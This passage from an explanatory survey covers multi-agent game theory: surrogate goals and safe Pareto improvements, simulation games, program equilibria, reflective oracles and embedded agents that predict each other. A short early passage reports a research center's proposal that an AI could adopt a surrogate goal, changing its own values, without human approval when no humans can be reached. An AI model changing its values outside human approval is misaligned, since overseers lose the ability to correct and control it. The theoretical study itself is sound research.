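An improvement that benefits everyone may still not appeal to individual agents. A might refuse to take part because it fears that B will raise its demand to 90% now that a failed negotiation is less harmful. The agenda discusses two possible safeguards. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demand as it would if the other side hadn't taken part. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demand as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, because it hopes the other side will, but have demanded only 50% if it had known otherwise. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

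If agents must pass the foreknowledge test, it may matter whether a program adopts its surrogate goal before or after it decides how to bargain. A program that adopts the goal first will take threats against the monument seriously when it decides how to bargain. A program that decides first, while planning to adopt the goal later, knows that damage to the monument won't hurt it and may take bigger risks. Researchers don't yet know whether the foreknowledge test is necessary.

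Agents may also prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents will each choose to join a form of renegotiation that leaves each at least as well off as if it had given in completely. The proof assumes that the agents commit without influencing each other's commitments, and that they don't expect anyone who stays out to bargain harder against those who join. They must also be able to verify what each other's programs would have done in different circumstances. A weaker agent might be unable to verify this about a superior predictor, even though the predictor could verify it about the weaker agent.

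Oesterheld has raised the more basic difficulty that showing a new way of bargaining is better than the old one doesn't show that it is the best one. If the program in the example would otherwise pay 70% of the time, it gains by adopting a surrogate goal, but it would gain more by becoming a refuser that the researcher could recognise.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that someone will accidentally rule them out. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. It also plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements, and to develop ways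 of using AI in its research. When it published this agenda, its researchers had found models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background material.

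## Mathematical theories of agents that model one another

Newcomb's predictor forecasts everyone without using any resources, and the researcher with the virus already has the trading program's code. But most other predictors have to decide whether a forecast is worth the resources it takes, and the agents they might forecast can guess that decision. Game theorists have worked out what happens when one player can buy a forecast of the other. A theory of two players who forecast each other is harder to build because each forecast has to account for the other.

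### Buying a forecast

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, add an option to an ordinary two-player game. One player, the simulator, can accept a fixed deduction from her payoff to learn exactly what the other player is about to do, and then make her best reply. The other player knows she has this option but can't tell whether she has used it.

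In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and Bobble keeps all $150,000. Bobble has shared some of the system's code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what it will do. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

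| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the bottom row, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks out and both get nothing. With the bottom row, there is also an equilibrium in which they usually do business. If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice's average payoff, in thousands of dollars, is 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates. These are equal when d is 7%. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so it is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six and otherwise simulates. Alice then averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

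Bobble can't be perfectly honest in this equilibrium. If it never defected, Alice would stop paying the programmer, and Bobble could then rob her.

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of simulating as the difference between what the simulator would earn if she knew the other player's action and what she can earn by choosing without knowing it:

value of simulating = Σ P(b) × max u(a, b) − max Σ P(b) × u(a, b)

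Here *a* is Alice's action, *b* is Bobble's, u is Alice's payoff, and both maximums are over *a*. When Bobble defects 7% of the time, Alice would average $23,250 if she knew his action for free and $16,250 if she didn't know it, so simulating is worth $7,000, exactly its price. The value and price of simulating must be equal in any equilibrium where the simulator simulates only some of the time. The value peaks at $20,000, when Bobble defects 20% of the time, so Alice would never pay more than that.

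Lowering the price of simulation doesn't make Alice simulate more often, because how often she simulates depends on Bobble's temptation to defect, which the price doesn't affect. If the price fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would defect only 1% of the time. Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750, and Bobble's would stay at $25,000.

The old equilibrium also remains. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, simulating earns Alice nothing on average even when she catches every defection, so she walks out without simulating. Bobble then loses nothing by continuing to defect. Simulation makes trust possible, but the players still have to reach the better equilibrium.

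The example belongs to a class that Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. They prove that, except in some games with ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the deduction from the simulating player's payoff for using it is small enough.

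### Who gains from simulation

In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10, and the simulator wins $1 if the numbers match and loses $1 if they don't. Without simulation, she loses an average of $0.80 a round. If she pays $0.10 to simulate the other player, she matches every time and earns $0.90, while he loses $1. Choosing at random doesn't help him, and a hidden coin wouldn't help Even in matching pennies, because simulation in this theory also reveals how random draws will turn out.

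In other games the simulator can lose. In the game below, Row is the simulator and her payoff comes first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better with Left whatever Row does, so if Row can't simulate him, she plays Down and gets 2, and Column gets 1. But if Column expects Row to simulate him, he can get 2 by playing Right, because he knows she will reply with Up.

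Suppose simulating reduces Row's payoff by 0.1. There is an equilibrium in which Column plays Right 95% of the time, while Row plays Up half the time and simulates the other half. Row averages 0.95 and Column averages 2. Row is free not to simulate, but she has no better option against Column's strategy. The original equilibrium still exists, but Row would be safer without the ability to simulate. Column gains in the same way as the human who wrote down 9 because the other player could foresee it.

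Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose Ann invites Ben to join a business that will earn each of them 100. Afterwards Ben protects his share with a four-letter password. If Ann guesses the password, she gets 200 and he ends up with −10, but if she guesses wrong, she goes to jail, which is worth −999 to her. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try, and Ben can safely join. If she could easily simulate his choice of password, she would rob him, so he would turn her down. Ann would be better off if she couldn't simulate him, but promising not to wouldn't help, because Ben can't check.

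Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which both players do best when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a moderate amount. One player gets an unfair deal if the simulator never simulates, the other gets one if she always does, and either can refuse to play. They also prove that it is computationally hard, in general, to tell whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every existing one.

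### When the simulator can't foresee the draw

A follow-up paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), lets the simulated player randomise in a way the simulator can't predict. In its example, a borrower, Bob, sends a robot to deal with Alice. For $2,000 she can find out how likely the robot is to cooperate, but not what it will do this time. If she lends it $100,000 and it cooperates, each side makes $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her money.

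A hidden coin protected Even in matching pennies, but here it stops Bob from earning Alice's trust. Instead of a robot that always cooperates, Bob could send one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still lend if she analysed it. By then she has already spent the $2,000, so she would lend to any robot that cooperates more than 100/120 (about 83.3%) of the time. Bob therefore does best with a robot just above that level. But lending to such a robot earns Alice almost nothing on average, which is too little to recover the $2,000, so she doesn't pay for the analysis. Without it, Bob might as well send a robot that always defects, so Alice walks out.

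Alice could avoid this if she could commit to analysing every robot and lending only to those that cooperate at least 95% of the time. Bob would then send a robot that cooperates 95% of the time, and Alice would average $12,000 after paying for the analysis, while Bob would average $24,000. The theory rules out such a commitment by assuming that a simulator always makes her best reply to what she learns. The judge who faced the prosecutor had the same trouble keeping to a stricter standard.

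Alice can also do better if she can trust the robot partially, for example by keeping her money somewhere taxed more heavily but harder to rob. The payoffs below are again in thousands of dollars, and walking out still leaves both with nothing.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | Each gains 20 | Each gains 10 |
| Robot defects | Alice loses 100 to Bob | Alice loses 25 to Bob |

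If the robot cooperates with probability p, Alice's average earnings, in thousands of dollars, are 120p − 100 with full trust and 35p − 25 with partial trust. Full trust is better for her when p is above 75/85, or about 88.2%. Bob now has a reason not to let p fall below that, because if Alice switched to partial trust, his average would drop from about $29,400 to $11,800. At 88.2%, Alice makes about $5,900 before paying for any analysis.

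In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice analyses the robot about 31% of the time and otherwise partially trusts it. Alice averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never helps both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before making his own. It can help both when they must also agree on which of several projects to pursue. Ben's password also stays safe from this kind of simulation if he chooses it at random, so in some games both players gain only if the simulator can't foresee random draws.

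### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it acts. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing only their own.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player always gets 1 more by defecting, so ordinary players who meet once both defect. But if both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both programs cooperate. If one player switched to any other program, the opponent's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1.

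This program is fragile, because a single extra space in the other's code would make it defect. Programs could simulate each other instead, but if each has to simulate the other before choosing, neither ever finishes. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two copies of this program play each other, the chain of simulations ends after ten programs on average. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 10% of the time.

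Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other's code can sustain any outcome the players could reach that gives each at least their maximin value. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, so readable code doesn't determine what each player gets. Two players dividing $10, for example, could be stuck with a program equilibrium that gives one of them $9.

### Priors that leave out the other player

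Players who can't read each other's code have to learn from behaviour. A Bayesian player updates its prior about the other player after each round and makes the best reply to what it expects. The prior has a grain of truth if it gives some probability to what the other player really does.

By a classic theorem, a player who meets this condition eventually forecasts the entire future as accurately as one likes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from Google, builds on this result. The player's total error is also limited. If its prior gives the truth a probability w, the expected total error over all rounds is at most −ln(w), on the same logarithmic scale that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur. With w at 1 in 1,000, the expected total is at most 6.9, however long the game lasts. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the theorem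 in 1993 to show that Bayesian players with a grain of truth end up playing something close to a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game.

Giving both players a grain of truth at once is difficult. Suppose Even and Odd each think the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias. Even's best reply is to show whichever side Odd has shown more often. Odd's prior covers only biased coins, so it excludes this fixed rule. If Odd adds the rule to its prior and comes to believe it, Odd's best reply is to show whichever side Odd itself has shown less often. Even's prior excludes that rule, and if Even adds it, Even's best reply changes again. Theories with finite depths of mentalising avoid this regress by making every agent assume that the other reasons less deeply than it does.

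John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in many repeated games, if the players' priors cover a rich enough variety of strategies and treat both players alike, the players' own best replies fall outside what those priors let them learn to predict. Both players can then be rational given their own beliefs and still never learn to predict each other.

More computing power doesn't remove the problem. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that plans using a universal prior over, roughly, every environment a program could generate. But no program can carry out AIXI's planning, so AIXI's hypotheses don't include a world that contains another AIXI. A solution needs a set of hypotheses that includes the best replies of agents who use that same set.

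### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

In computer science, an "oracle" is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle can't answer every question about programs that consult it. A stronger oracle can, but it can't answer every question about programs that consult the stronger oracle, and so on without end.

In 2015 Fallenstein and other researchers proved that a single oracle can answer questions about all these programs if it sometimes answers at random. A program may ask this reflective oracle whether some program, possibly itself, prints 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

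Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program's own chance of printing 1 is greater than 50%, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because always answering yes would make the chance 0% and always answering no would make it 100%. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer at random, saying yes half the time, so that the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly 50%. If the program asked about 90% instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 10% of the time, and the program would print 1 with a probability of exactly 90%.

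Ismael's box has two lights, and any prediction it is given about which one will flash will be wrong. The reflective oracle avoids this problem because it works with probabilities, and a forecast of 50% can be correct even for a program designed to contradict it.

The same reasoning gives two players an equilibrium. Suppose Even asks the oracle whether Odd's chance of showing heads is above 50%, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Odd asks the same about Even and does the opposite. If Odd's chance were above 50%, Even would always show heads, so Odd would always show tails, which is a contradiction. A chance below 50% leads to a contradiction too. Both must therefore show heads exactly half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, so neither player gains anything from having a perfect forecast of the other's probabilities.

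Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to solve the grain-of-truth problem for agents like AIXI. Their agents consider every environment that a program with access to the oracle could generate. Such a program can also carry out the agents' own planning, so each agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain the other agents. The researchers also showed that a program could approximate one of these oracles by repeatedly revising its guesses. Each answer would eventually settle, but nobody could tell when it had.

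### Agents that predict themselves

The agents in that solution form beliefs about everything except their own behaviour. A later version of AIXI also predicts its own future actions, so it needs to plan only one step ahead and can predict what it will do after that. This requires a second grain of truth, because its real behaviour must be among its hypotheses about itself. Cole Wyeth and colleagues showed in 2025 that reflective oracles can provide this too.

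In another 2025 paper, Meulemans and colleagues go further by combining the two sets of beliefs. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe", which describes both the agent and its environment. The agent updates its beliefs about universes when it acts as well as when it observes, and it chooses actions as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends.

This lets an agent use its own choice as evidence about similar agents. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the other is a copy and a 99% chance that it is an unrelated player.

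Let q be the probability that the other player is a copy. A copy will make the same choice, so cooperating with it yields 2 instead of 1, an expected gain of q × (2 − 1). Against an unrelated player, cooperating always yields 1 less than defecting, an expected loss of (1 − q) × 1. An agent therefore cooperates once q passes 50%. The copies begin by defecting, but each matching move raises q. Suppose q starts at 0.01 and each round halves the chance that an unrelated player would have defected every time. After seven rounds that chance is 1 in 128, and q is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/128), or about 56%. Both copies cooperate from the eighth round on.

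The outcome depends heavily on the prior. If each agent had initially believed that 2% of unrelated players always defect, q could never rise above about 34%, and the two copies would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should give copies a higher prior probability, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of the same size.

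Cooperation between the copies isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either copy would gain by defecting if the other's choice stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues define two other kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, every agent correctly predicts what happens and does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what a different choice would reveal. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also agree on how to judge what a different choice would reveal. Cooperation between the copies can be an equilibrium of either kind.

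Their main theorem says that, for any margin of error, agents in a repeated game will eventually be within that margin of a subjective embedded equilibrium, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. It makes four main assumptions:

- Every agent's prior gives some probability to the true universe, which includes all the agents and the way they learn.
- The prior rules out no possible sequence of actions, so that the agent can evaluate choices it would never make.
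- Every agent plans perfectly, however far ahead it needs to look.
- The game goes on forever, and every agent sees all past actions and knows its own payoffs.

If all the agents also share the same prior, they approach an embedded equilibrium. A similar theorem covers agents that make private observations. Reflective oracles can satisfy the first assumption, and so can a new kind of oracle that answers questions only about one universal predictor's forecasts. The new oracle limits how many questions an agent may ask, so agents that use it have to plan approximately, looking further ahead and making smaller errors over time. Agents that always look the same number of steps ahead may never learn to plan well.

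The theorem doesn't specify how long any of this takes. Under the universal prior, a universe that needs a million bits to describe has a prior probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). This allows a total error of roughly 693,000, enough for a million yes-or-no forecasts no better than coin tosses.

Meulemans and colleagues say their framework captures some of the main ideas of functional decision theory (FDT) without its impossible suppositions. It does so for cooperation between copies, but their agent would also pay the termite blackmailer, as other EDT followers do. Learning wouldn't correct this, because the agent's forecasts would already be accurate. Homeowners who get the letter and pay don't have termites.

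### Mistakes that accurate forecasts don't reveal

An agent can predict everything that happens and still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a shopkeeper pays a gang every month because he is sure it would burn down his shop if he refused, when in fact it would do nothing. He correctly predicts that he will pay and that the shop will be safe, so nothing he sees contradicts his belief about the gang. He and the gang are in a subjective equilibrium, which could last forever.

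In repeated games where everyone sees all the moves and knows the payoffs, this kind of mistake does little harm to conventional Bayesian players. Kalai and Lehrer proved that these players' behaviour always matches some Nash equilibrium. The result fails when agents are unsure what rewards other actions would bring. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, can then form a subjective equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs.

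Embedded agents, which treat their own actions as evidence about the world, may be even easier to trap than conventional ones. A conventional agent might believe that refusing would cause a disaster, while an embedded agent could also believe that refusing would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. Either agent would have to refuse to find out that it was wrong. Some learning methods make an agent test its beliefs by acting on hypotheses chosen at random, which can eventually lead it to the best policy. But a test can also do permanent damage, and if the gang's threat is real, the shopkeeper may be able to refuse only once.

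### Equal players and unequal ones

Theories of mutual modelling treat the players as equals in predictive power. In a program game, each program can read the other. Agents with a reflective oracle may have different priors and goals, but they all consult the same oracle, whose answers are already consistent with one another. Meulemans and colleagues regard this shared oracle as a crucial assumption and hope later work can drop it. Their agents are also uncomputable.

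Simulation games give one player only a narrow advantage. The simulator learns the other player's choice, or the probabilities behind it, and replies to it. She can't try thousands of messages on her model of him and send the one that works best, as the stronger agent does in *Diagonalization*. These games therefore cover exploitation but leave out most manipulation, and they leave out threats because she always makes her best reply. The simulated player also reasons at least as well as she does. In equilibrium, he knows the payoffs, how much simulating reduces her payoff and how often she will do it, and he can work out his best strategy perfectly.

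These theories prove much less about an agent with limited computing power that faces a strictly stronger one. The convergence theorem can apply to the stronger agent's forecasts, because its prior can include the weaker agent, but it guarantees nothing about the weaker agent's forecasts, because that agent's prior leaves out the stronger one. The weaker agent may keep losing and blame bad luck, as the Bayesian bettor did against a predictor. Meulemans and colleagues cite a more formal example by Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in which an agent predicts both its actions and its observations but considers only hypotheses that programs can generate. The agent never learns certain hostile sequences that fall outside those hypotheses. Swap regret and infra-Bayesianism offer a weaker agent some protection because neither requires an accurate model of the opponent.

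Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical versions of their agents will probably lack a full grain of truth. They leave open whether the agents' forecasts would then get slightly worse or fail badly. An agent that faces a superior predictor needs to know which, because its model of that predictor will almost certainly be incomplete.
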